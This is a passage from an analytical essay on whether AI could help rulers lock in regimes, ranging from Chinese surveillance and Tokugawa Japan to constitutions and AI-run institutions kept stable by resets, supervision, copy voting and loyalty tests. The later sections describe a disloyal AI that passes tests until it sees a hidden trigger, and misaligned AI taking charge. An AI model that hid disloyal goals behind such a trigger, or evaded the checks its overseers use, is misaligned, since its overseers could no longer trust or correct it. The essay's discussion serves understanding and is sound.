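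This case only partly supports the argument. The health codes tracked exposure to a virus, not disloyalty. In Henan, officials misused the codes, which a more accurate app would not have prevented. The city of Zhengzhou later punished five of them. The central leadership had chosen zero-COVID and could have ended it regardless of the app's results. It had also begun to relax the rules on 11 November, two weeks before the protests spread, as a more contagious variant made outbreaks harder to stop. The protests may have hastened the end of the policy, but they were not the only cause.

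The codes may still have made the regime more rigid by making an unpopular policy easier to enforce, and so easier to keep. When the government dropped the policy, winter had begun and many old people were not fully vaccinated. By several outside estimates, more than a million people died in the following months.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that AI strengthens political control concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government purchase contracts. They found that police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest rose in a prefecture, the administrative area below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the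 next quarter.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether police AI curbed unrest. Police buy the AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Certain combinations of weather conditions, such as thunder and visibility, made local unrest more likely on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation shift toward such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same shift raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less.

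A larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras roughly halved the effect of weather on unrest, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either. This suggests that the result came from policing and not from a general advantage of governments that readily adopt new technology.

The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

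Their finding is compatible with the calibration dilemma, because recognising a known face is much easier than predicting which stranger will become a threat. In Moscow, for example, police have used the metro's facial-recognition system to identify past protesters and arrest them before planned protests, according to a study that Bernard (2026) describes in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen a regime in this way.

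However, fewer protests may leave a ruler with less information. People who fear the cameras may pretend to be loyal, so officials see calm while anger grows. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, not private opinion, so their results cannot rule this out.

AI might also help rulers learn more about the public. Roberts suggests that a government could use it to process large amounts of information quickly, without relying on human informants, who have their own incentives. In the same interview with Truex, her colleague Jennifer Pan replied that nobody yet knows whether this will be a net gain, since the same models also produce far more text for the government to sort through.

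### Seeing and enforcing

A ruler who has identified opponents still needs people to act against them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, but enough armed men still obeyed the regime to suppress it.

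AI may also make disobedience harder. Civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what civil servants do or want. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI is making them easier to observe by merging records that officials once kept in separate systems. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who Gunitsky thinks probably objected because it worked too well.

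A ruler could go further and replace officials with AI, but Gunitsky expects that the ruler would then depend on the engineers who maintain it. They could delay a warning or hide a threat without the ruler or any aides noticing. A regime that rents its AI from another country could also lose access to it. In June 2026, for instance, a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

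### Would better AI help?

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that no future AI will solve the calibration problem. Their arithmetic is correct for a single check that is 99% accurate, but accuracy can rise and the police can check an alarm again before acting on it. The following table shows the results for their million people:

| Method | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
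| One check, 99% accurate | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| One check, 99.99% accurate | 10.0 | 100 |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 9.8 | 100 |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 5,050 |

Two checks help this much only if they make different mistakes. If one flags people who phone known dissidents and the other flags people who meet them, both would wrongly flag a dentist with several dissident patients.

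China's censors already work in two stages. AI scans posts first, Law writes, and human reviewers make the final judgement, especially in ambiguous cases. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that human checks create a backlog. If each review takes half an hour, 10,000 alarms require 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three officers. That many alarms every day would require 625 officers working eight-hour shifts. AI that could review a file as well as an officer would remove most of this backlog. But Law finds it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's spending on public security.

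Other limits would remain even with much better AI. Someone who will join a protest next week may not know it yet. Many of the protesters in November 2022 were reacting to a fire that killed ten people days earlier in Urumqi, a city under a long lockdown. Their response could not have been predicted from their October records. Opponents will also keep changing their behaviour to avoid detection, so a model will usually be somewhat behind them.

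How far the model falls behind depends on how quickly the government can retrain it, and some of the delay comes from the government's own rules. Since March 2022, major Chinese platforms have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. They must update these filings when the algorithms change, and a major update can lead to a security review. The government could streamline this process by administrative decision, without any scientific advance.

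Bureaucracy also distorts the data. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials hide unrest when Beijing demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance, much as Soviet factory managers adjusted their figures to suit planners. A model trained on such reports will reproduce their errors and make them look precise. A government could avoid part of this problem by having AI read the original records, and an institution with no human officials might avoid more of it. But if leaders punished people for bad news, engineers would have reason to adjust the system until it stopped reporting it.

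A ruler can use the same information to enforce a policy or to correct it. Police can use messages complaining about a lockdown to find the people who wrote them, which makes the lockdown easier to keep in place. The government can also learn from those messages that the policy is failing. If China's leaders had acted on such complaints in the spring of 2022, they might have vaccinated more old people and reopened before the winter.

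## What happens when rulers freeze institutions, ranks or technologies?

China's leaders could drop zero-COVID within weeks because it was only a policy. Other rulers have frozen much more than a policy. A regime may try to freeze its terminal goal, its institutional forms (such as a monarchy or a senate), its status order (who ranks above whom) or its technology. Each choice makes the regime vulnerable to a different kind of change and leaves it with different things to alter in response.

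| What the ruler fixes | What threatens it | What the ruler can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Rivals with better tools; loss of a material or skill | Diplomacy, laws, organisation, ranks |
| Status order | Trade that enriches low-ranking people; wars that need their talents | Weapons, policies, the duties of each rank |
| Institutional forms | New tasks; rising groups with no place in the old forms | Policies, staff, weapons, unofficial practice |
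| Terminal goal | Value drift; conditions in which survival requires what the goal forbids | Anything the goal does not specify |

Rulers often freeze some combination of institutions, ranks and technologies at once, because they expect freezing one to protect another. New technology can spread new beliefs. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the printing press, which played a significant part in spreading Protestantism. A ruler with no interest in printing itself may still restrict it to protect a religion.

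### Tokugawa Japan

Japan's Tokugawa rulers fixed ranks and institutions and limited foreign contact for about 250 years. After more than a century of civil war, Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. The emperor stayed in Kyoto with little power, while about 260 lords governed their own domains under the shogun. To keep the lords from rebelling, the shogunate made them spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The journeys and the second household also used up money the lords might have spent on soldiers.

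Samurai were hereditary warriors, and most lived on fixed stipends of rice. Together with their families, they made up roughly one in fifteen people. Officials mainly distinguished warriors, villagers, townspeople and outcast groups, so many historians now regard the pyramid of warriors, farmers, artisans and merchants often shown in textbooks as a Confucian ideal.

In the 1630s the shogunate banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, stopped the lords from building large ships and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries had made many converts. It confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki, and some lords managed relations with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu in the north. The historian Ronald Toby and others therefore object to calling Japan a "closed country", a term that a Japanese translator coined only in 1801.

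These limits helped the regime last. The western lords could no longer grow rich from overseas trade or look for foreign allies, and subjects could no longer form a loyalty outside the state through Christianity. After crushing a largely Christian rebellion in 1638, the shogunate fought no major war for over two centuries. Peasants protested thousands of times, but they usually wanted lower taxes or better officials and seldom challenged the regime itself.

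The rulers also worked around the ranks they had fixed. As cities grew, many samurai fell into debt to merchants who officially ranked below them, and in 1789 the shogunate cancelled many of its retainers' debts. From 1723 it topped up the pay of lower-ranking samurai while they held senior posts, so it could promote able men without raising their hereditary stipends. Samurai families also adopted capable sons when they had no suitable heir.

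### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese later turned away from firearms largely by choice, partly because a gun let a poorly trained peasant kill an expert swordsman. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a similar account, in which Japan almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853.

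Other historians dispute this. David Howell has shown that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, and the lords still had arsenals. The shogunate did restrict gunmaking, but the end of the wars also removed most of the demand for guns, and with it the pressure to improve them. Japanese guns changed little over the next two centuries, while European armies replaced the matchlock with the flintlock and then with rifles.

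### The fall of the shogunate

The shogunate had warning of the crisis, because the Dutch sent it regular reports on world events. In 1842, after learning that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, the shogunate withdrew an order to fire on foreign ships. It rejected the Dutch king's advice to open the country in 1844. The domain of Saga built a furnace for casting iron cannon in 1850. In 1852 the Dutch warned that an American fleet was coming.

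Commodore Matthew Perry reached Edo Bay in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Edo received much of its food by sea, and the shogunate had no navy to break a blockade. Within months it lifted its ban on large ships. It opened two ports to the Americans in 1854, and in 1858 it signed treaties that opened more ports, limited Japan's tariffs and put foreigners under their own consuls' courts.

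Preparing for foreign enemies weakened the shogunate's control at home. In 1853 its chief minister asked the lords for advice on foreign policy, which encouraged them to expect a say. In 1862 the shogunate reduced their time in Edo to about a hundred days every three years and let the hostages leave, partly so that the lords could spend more on coastal defence. Choshu, a western domain hostile to the shogunate, bought modern rifles and trained commoners to fight alongside samurai. In 1866 it defeated a much larger army the shogunate had sent to punish it. French officers were still training the shogun's troops when Choshu and another western domain, Satsuma, led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

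The hostage system protected the shogunate against its most familiar danger, much as the firebreaks protect Carlson and Doyle's forest. It became a liability when the country needed well-armed lords.

Isolation was only part of the shogunate's problem. China had traded far more with Europe and still lost to Britain, so a more open Japan might also have fallen behind the industrial powers. But with a navy and more experience of diplomacy, the shogunate might have negotiated better terms and kept more authority over the lords. Isolation probably helped the regime survive its first two centuries but made its last crisis worse.

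The victors had rallied supporters with the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians". Choshu and Satsuma gave up on expulsion after Western warships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864. Once in power, their leaders kept the emperor and the aim of an independent Japan, but changed nearly everything else. They abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873, and ended samurai stipends and the right to wear swords in 1876, although most of them were samurai themselves. The shogunate could not have made such changes without destroying the order it was trying to preserve.

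### How long do constitutions last?

Japan is a single case, but hundreds of governments have used constitutions to set down the institutions they meant to keep. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 600 had ended, meaning that a government had formally suspended the constitution or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. The paper estimates that half of constitutions end within 18 years.

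They wanted to know whether constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend. To measure ease of amendment, they estimated how each procedure, such as the size of majority required, affected the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then calculated that chance for each constitution as if its country were average in every other way. They did not simply count amendments, because a country in turmoil may both amend and replace its constitution often. Finally, they used a survival model, which estimates the risk that a constitution will end at each age, to compare constitutions that are easy to amend with those that are hard to amend, while allowing for wars, coups and other influences.

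A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 0.7% a year for the easier one and 4% for the harder one.

Elkins and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that leaders have less reason to discard a constitution that constrains them if they can amend it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and he annulled it in 1937. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina secured amendments that let them run again, and those constitutions survived.

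The 2007 model assumes that each step toward easier amendment reduces a constitution's risk of death by the same proportion, so it could not detect a point at which a constitution becomes too flexible. In their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the same three researchers used about 935 constitutional systems and found that flexibility generally helped constitutions last, but that those easiest to amend were especially fragile. Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, summarises their reasoning that people may stop regarding a completely flexible constitution as a source of lasting rules.

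Friedman applies the book's framework to New Hampshire. The state's 1776 constitution had no amendment procedure and lasted eight years, though its drafters meant it only as a wartime measure. The 1784 constitution provided for regular revision and is still in force. The United States Constitution is a major exception to the pattern. The 2009 book scored its ease of amendment at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the Constitution has lasted more than 230 years, perhaps partly because judges have reinterpreted it.

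Two of the three researchers later cast doubt on their earlier result, which had inferred ease of amendment from formal procedures. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that these procedures predicted constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", meaning its shared attitudes toward amending the constitution. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) gives the example of Britain, where no special procedure protects constitutional rules but politicians hesitate to change them. A ruler may therefore not be able to make a regime flexible just by writing an easy amendment rule.

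A constitution can also outlast the regime that wrote it, or be replaced while the regime continues. Chile kept Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution, heavily amended, after it returned to democracy. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, mostly under authoritarian governments. Even when a constitution survives through amendment, its founders may lose what they cared about. If the founders of Brazil's constitutions mainly wanted to stop presidents from staying in office, they failed in the 1990s as they had in 1937.

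### A core that nobody may amend

A constitution can protect a few provisions more strongly than the rest. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, describe this as a common way to combine rigidity with flexibility. Cain and Noll (2009), in *Malleable Constitutions*, recommend that American states make individual rights hard to change and the details of government easy to change.

Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. This "eternity clause" still leaves a lot open. Germany must have states, for instance, but it can redraw their borders or merge them. Two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers can change most of the constitution's text, and they have done so more than sixty times, including when West Germany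 rearmed in the 1950s and when it took in East Germany in 1990.

The clause depends on people willing to enforce it. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment, but a government that controlled the army could ignore the court. The Basic Law also allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

Some constitutions protect very specific details from amendment. Turkey's, for example, forbids any change to the provision that makes Ankara the capital. In March 1861 the United States Congress tried to protect slavery in a similar way, by approving an amendment that would have barred later amendments from letting Congress abolish it in the states. Too few states ratified the amendment, and the Civil War began the following month. Even if enough states had ratified it, it probably would not have held once the two sides were willing to fight over slavery.

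### Broad and narrow goals

Many different states of the world would satisfy a broad goal, such as "Japan should be independent", but very few would satisfy a narrow one, such as "keep this dynasty, these ranks and these customs". Ashby's law implies that a regime with a narrow goal needs more responses to keep the outcome within bounds. It also has fewer available, because the goal rules out changes to ranks and customs.

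A narrow goal can also fail in more ways. Suppose a ruler wants to keep a dynasty, a system of ranks, a state religion and closed ports, and each has a 90% chance of lasting through any given century, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all four is 66% after one century and 12% after five. If the ruler would be content with keeping any one of them, the chance of success after five centuries is 97%.

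Real institutions usually depend on one another. In Japan, for instance, the hostage system, the domains and samurai privileges all disappeared within fifteen years. Because a single crisis can destroy all the linked features, there is less advantage in being content with any one of them.

*AGI and Lock-in* lists several fairly broad goals among its examples of what an institution might preserve. One is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which leaves almost everything else open. Another is to always do what a particular group of people would have wanted. This could be broad or narrow, since the group might want its descendants to prosper in whatever way they can or to live exactly as it did.

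Many rulers have a narrow goal, such as keeping their own family in power. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992 reserves the throne for the sons of the kingdom's founder and their descendants. In 2013 North Korea revised its guiding principles to call for loyalty to the Kim bloodline. One motive is self-interest, since a goal that any competent government could achieve gives the ruler's family no special place. Supporters may also insist on a narrow goal. The samurai served the Tokugawa partly in return for rank and income, so a shogun who offered only to preserve Japan's independence would have had little to keep them loyal.

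### Values and the institutions that sustain them

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular person or regime persists. He is concerned with how good the long-term future will be, and different regimes can carry the same values forward. One of his examples is America's founders, who put liberal values into a constitution. Those values have survived in a modified but recognisable form for over 250 years, though the founders are long dead and their country has changed enormously.

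If that is right, a ruler with a broad goal should be willing to lose the dynasty, the ranks and even the regime, as long as successors share the goal. But institutions also shape what people value. Elkins and colleagues argue that a lasting constitution can strengthen citizens' attachment to their country and teach them what to demand of their government. A ruler who replaces the institutions may therefore change the next generation's values without intending to.

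German reunification provides some evidence that values can outlive the institutions that encouraged them. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, years after the Communist regime had gone, East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to think the state should provide for people's needs. The difference was shrinking, and they estimated that it would take 20 to 40 years, or about one to two generations, to disappear.

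A ruler with a broad goal therefore can't treat every institution as a replaceable tool, since some of them may be what keeps people committed to the goal, and it is hard to know in advance which ones. A ruler who wants everyone to honour a particular religion might suspect that the village schools matter more than the priesthood, but closing the schools to find out could lose a generation of believers. A cautious ruler might freeze both, and would then have less room to adapt even though the goal was broad.

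## How could an AI-run institution keep its goals fixed while its methods change?

A ruler who cannot tell which schools, ranks or rituals keep people committed to a goal may forbid changes to all of them to be safe. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution could avoid this by storing its goal as an AI mind able to judge new cases, with identical copies kept in many places. Other AI systems with the same goal would do all the essential work, learning and changing their methods as the world changed. When an unforeseen case arose, the institution would start up an unchanged copy of the stored mind and ask for its judgement.

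The three argue that this is feasible, without claiming that anyone will or should do it. They consider the argument solid on storing goals, and they are also confident that a dominant institution, one with no military or economic rival able to challenge it, could defend itself. They are less certain that engineers can give AI the intended goals and that those goals would then stay the same. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. On balance, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

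### Storing a goal as a mind

People have mostly passed on their goals through teaching and writing, and both leave gaps. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates, and they didn't record enough of their views for us to work out the answer. A ruler who left only a written law that everyone must honour a particular religion would have the same problem. Centuries later, officials might have to decide whether a family honours it by having a machine recite the prayers, and with no answer in the text, they would fall back on their own opinions.

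An institution could consult a stored AI mind when it is unclear how its goals apply. The AI could spend years discussing borderline cases with the founders while they were alive, and the institution could keep a huge amount of data about them to help predict their views. The stored mind could instead be a whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person would. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI to arrive before emulation and to give its designers more control. Copies of a person would also have that person's faults, since human values drift and each copy might put its own happiness first.

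### Copies and error correction

A stored mind is a long string of digits, and over millions of years accidents will change some of them. The simplest fix is to keep several copies of each digit and restore the most common value. The chance that random damage alters most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar protection with much less extra storage.

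The same method works for computation. The institution can break a calculation into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. To keep the overall error rate constant, the number of machines per step has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation with a trillion steps therefore needs about twice as many machines per step as one with a million.

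Earthquakes and fires damage many digits at once, so the copies also have to be far apart. Suppose the institution has five sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and rebuilds a lost site from the others by the year's end. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in 10 billion. Over a million years, the chance of such a loss is about one in 10,000.

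The economist Robin Hanson doubts that durable software means durable values. He writes in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that software is already immortal in this sense, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". *Will World Government Rot?*, on the same blog, explains that as programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, its parts come to depend on one another, and every further change takes more work. Eventually the owners discard the program and write a new one.

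This objection applies to software that people keep modifying. An archived mind that nobody edits does not decay in this way, although the institution has to keep machines that can run it. The working systems are at greater risk because they have to change, and the goal could get lost when new systems replace them. Finnveden and colleagues propose that trusted systems test the replacements first.

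### Staff that share the goal

Error correction preserves whatever is in the stored mind, including any mistakes its makers left there. The plan assumes that someone will have solved the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is unsolved and may be very difficult, but argue that an institution seeking lock-in needs to solve only an easier version.

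Human-level AI would be enough to run such an institution, so nobody would have to align systems far more capable than people. A dominant institution could forbid unaligned AI, so its own systems would not have to compete with unaligned ones, and engineers could spend a long time studying each system. Small errors in the AI's goal could also be tolerable. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently from its creators, provided it stops flagrant violations and rarely disturbs ordinary life. A ruler with a narrow goal, such as preserving an exact set of customs, would have less room for such errors.

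However, only an institution that already dominates is free to use slow and expensive methods. A government still racing its rivals would have to align its AI under pressure, and might gain dominance with systems whose goals were wrong. If nobody solves alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge rather than ordinary politics to resume.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from people, whose loyalty can always waver (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

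### Resets, supervision and tests

Error correction ensures that a machine runs its program correctly, but an AI that learns changes even when it runs correctly, and its goals might change too. How likely that is depends on how its goals relate to the rest of what it knows. Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards meant to work even if individual systems' goals sometimes drift.

One way to keep the institution's goals fixed is to reset its AI systems often. An AI that checks customs forms needs little memory of past forms, so the institution could return it to a tested state every evening. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described an army, a bureaucracy and a police force staffed by copies of one emulated person with tested loyalties. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short period of work.

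Other jobs take years to learn. An AI that designs power stations can't start from scratch each morning, so copies of it that have changed much less would supervise it. Each new design would need their approval. The copies would spend far less time on the subject, so they might not recognise the best design, but they could block a disastrous one.

An AI-run institution could keep a complicated goal fixed without every worker understanding it. A small group of interpreters could decide what the goal requires, and the workers would need only to predict the interpreters' views and be willing to follow them. Supervisors could check the workers' predictions and their willingness separately, and a loyal worker who was unsure would ask the interpreters. Relying on one interpreter would create a single point of failure, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several and settling their disagreements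 before anyone acts.

The institution would also keep testing its AI systems, for instance by simulating a coup and watching how each one behaved. Testers at least as capable as the system should notice and remove any clue that would reveal the test. But they cannot simulate every situation. A disloyal AI could behave well until someone showed it the factors of a certain enormous number, which the testers could not find but the AI could quickly check by multiplying them together. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever it received an unprecedented input, and would use tools that read its internal computations to look for disloyal plans. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the necessary resources could eventually build AI transparent enough for this.

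In *Shulman On Superorgs*, an Overcoming Bias reply to the 2010 paper, Hanson raised possible drawbacks of such methods. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind, and the best mind on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. An institution that allows only short-lived copies of one mind would therefore innovate less. Hanson also expects divergent values to be expensive to detect, and points out that people within teams and firms share values more closely than people within nations do.

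A reset removes useful lessons along with any drift, so an institution that resets its systems more often loses more adaptive capacity. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a partial solution. For each skill, the institution could look for the smallest change to a trusted AI that adds the skill, test the result thoroughly, and use that version as the new starting point for resets. This preserves lessons that someone has identified as useful, but it does less to preserve unnoticed differences like those that improved the official code in March's model, where members who disagreed with the code were the only source of correction.

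Resetting or deleting human minds in this way would be gravely wrong, and Finnveden and colleagues note that the same may be true of AI minds. An unscrupulous ruler might do it anyway.

### Votes among copies

For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original mind and give each a different summary of the facts, with the arguments in a different order. The copies could discuss the case, suggest how to brief further copies, and vote. If their verdict depended on the order of the arguments, something other than the goal would be influencing it.

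To check for drift, the institution could give a copy of its AI that knows little about the case a fair summary of what a better-informed copy wants. If the less-informed copy is confident that the proposal breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken, the institution would suspect drift. When the copies can't agree, the institution could choose an option that isn't the best but is certainly not catastrophic. It might also keep its systems away from the information that caused the problem, though they would then learn less.

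Voting works very well against random mistakes. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p, the chance that a single copy misjudges a hard case, is 1%, a panel of three misjudges about 0.03% of hard cases. With one hard case a year for a million years, a single copy would misjudge about 10,000 and a panel of three about 300, while a panel of seven would probably misjudge none.

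But copies of one mind share its flaws. If the original misunderstood what the founders meant by "honour", every copy will misunderstand it too, and they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The table shows how often a majority errs when each copy is wrong 1% of the time:

| Copies voting | All mistakes independent | Half of each copy's mistakes shared by all | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
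| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 1% |

Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation ρ between voters' mistakes. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N correlated votes are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the table's middle case ρ is about 0.5, so a thousand copies are worth roughly two independent voters. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that adding voters cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from a persistent correlation.

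Even AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

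Using models from different families can help. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly. A group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its members are GPT models with the same pattern of errors.

These experiments measured knowledge and reasoning, not loyalty to a goal, so they do not show how often copies of a future AI would drift together. But they do suggest that independent drift should not be assumed by default. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting as a remedy only for drift that is effectively random. Briefing the copies differently should make some of their mistakes more independent, but it can't correct a flaw they all inherited from the original. To catch such a flaw, the institution would need judges of different designs. Those judges might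 interpret the goal differently from the start, and the institution would then have to decide which interpretation matched what the founders meant.

Five distant sites running the same mind would also share any weakness, like the two computers on the Ariane 5 rocket, so an attacker who found a message that corrupted one copy could send it to all of them. Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty that Finnveden and colleagues mention about how much control a dominant institution would need, because in a centralised world, a hack might do worldwide damage that would be impossible in a decentralised one.

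### Ageing, succession and disloyal staff

If the safeguards worked, they would remove several causes that have changed regimes in the past. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. Deng's reversal of Mao's policies is an example. An AI system does not age, and an institution with copies of it in many places would not lose its leader to an assassin.

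The same essay cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if ageing did not exist. The two findings are compatible, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, but a regime that outlives its leader may get a successor with different aims. Storing the founder's goals mainly addresses the problem of succession.

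Disloyal staff are a larger threat to the ruler personally. In many coups and revolutions, soldiers or police either seized power or stood aside while others did, and an army of aligned AI would do neither. Gunitsky warned that a ruler who automated the bureaucracy would depend on the engineers who maintained it, but in the full version of the plan, AI would replace those engineers too. The danger would be greatest before then, because human engineers would have to build the first systems and could secretly make them loyal to someone else.

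In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky adds that governments have never been able to monitor everything that happens in their territory. If people lived as software in a virtual environment, whoever ran the servers could watch everything and program the environment to reset whenever a key feature changed. Karnofsky finds this possibility frightening and is "far from confident" in the reasoning. In this account, technology seems less likely to remove competition between societies than any other cause of change.

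### An AGI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions in a 2025 Forethought essay. A government would train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It would then either let the AGI run the country or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning was unclear. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that later versions had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

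With a written constitution, each generation of judges interprets the text using its own values, and enforcement depends on people willing to obey the judges. An AGI could interpret the text as its founders did and enforce that interpretation. But the founders may not have agreed on one. In 1791, a few years after the US Constitution was drafted, Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison argued that it did not. A government that stored both men's minds would still need a rule for choosing between their interpretations.

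Enforcement by AGI might also change how flexible a constitution has to be. Elkins and colleagues argued that leaders have less reason to discard a constitution they can amend. But if every soldier and police officer obeyed the constitution, leaders could not discard it even if they wanted to. A badly written rule could then survive for as long as the AGI did.

MacAskill thinks that individual countries could do this without dominating the world, and that two countries could use AGI to enforce a treaty. Each would have to verify that the other's military AI followed the treaty. Shulman had proposed joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and regular resets would erase the secrets they had seen, so a country could admit them without exposing itself to attack.

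A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first stage and halves in each later stage, the leaders have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10% per stage, their chance of lasting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and it approaches zero as more stages pass.

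### Leaving some routes of change open

The same methods could protect a procedure instead of a particular result. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, a government's AI army would refuse an order to cancel an election but would accept a vote to abolish the state religion. Citizens could still change the government's goals by voting, even if they had no chance of winning a rebellion.

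The founders would have to specify these routes to change carefully. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI beings they create, and probably those of their own children. A ruling party could then create millions of new citizens who sincerely supported it, and win every election without breaking any rules. To keep voting a real source of change, the founders would have to limit who could create new voters and what preferences those voters could be given.

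## Can AI keep a goal unchanged while it learns?

A government that limits who can create new voters first has to decide who counts as a citizen. If someone makes a thousand copies of their own mind, the country may have a thousand more citizens or the same number as before. Founders who died before anyone could copy a mind may never have considered whether copies count. Even if the institution stores their instruction to "protect the citizens" exactly, it may still be unclear what the instruction requires.

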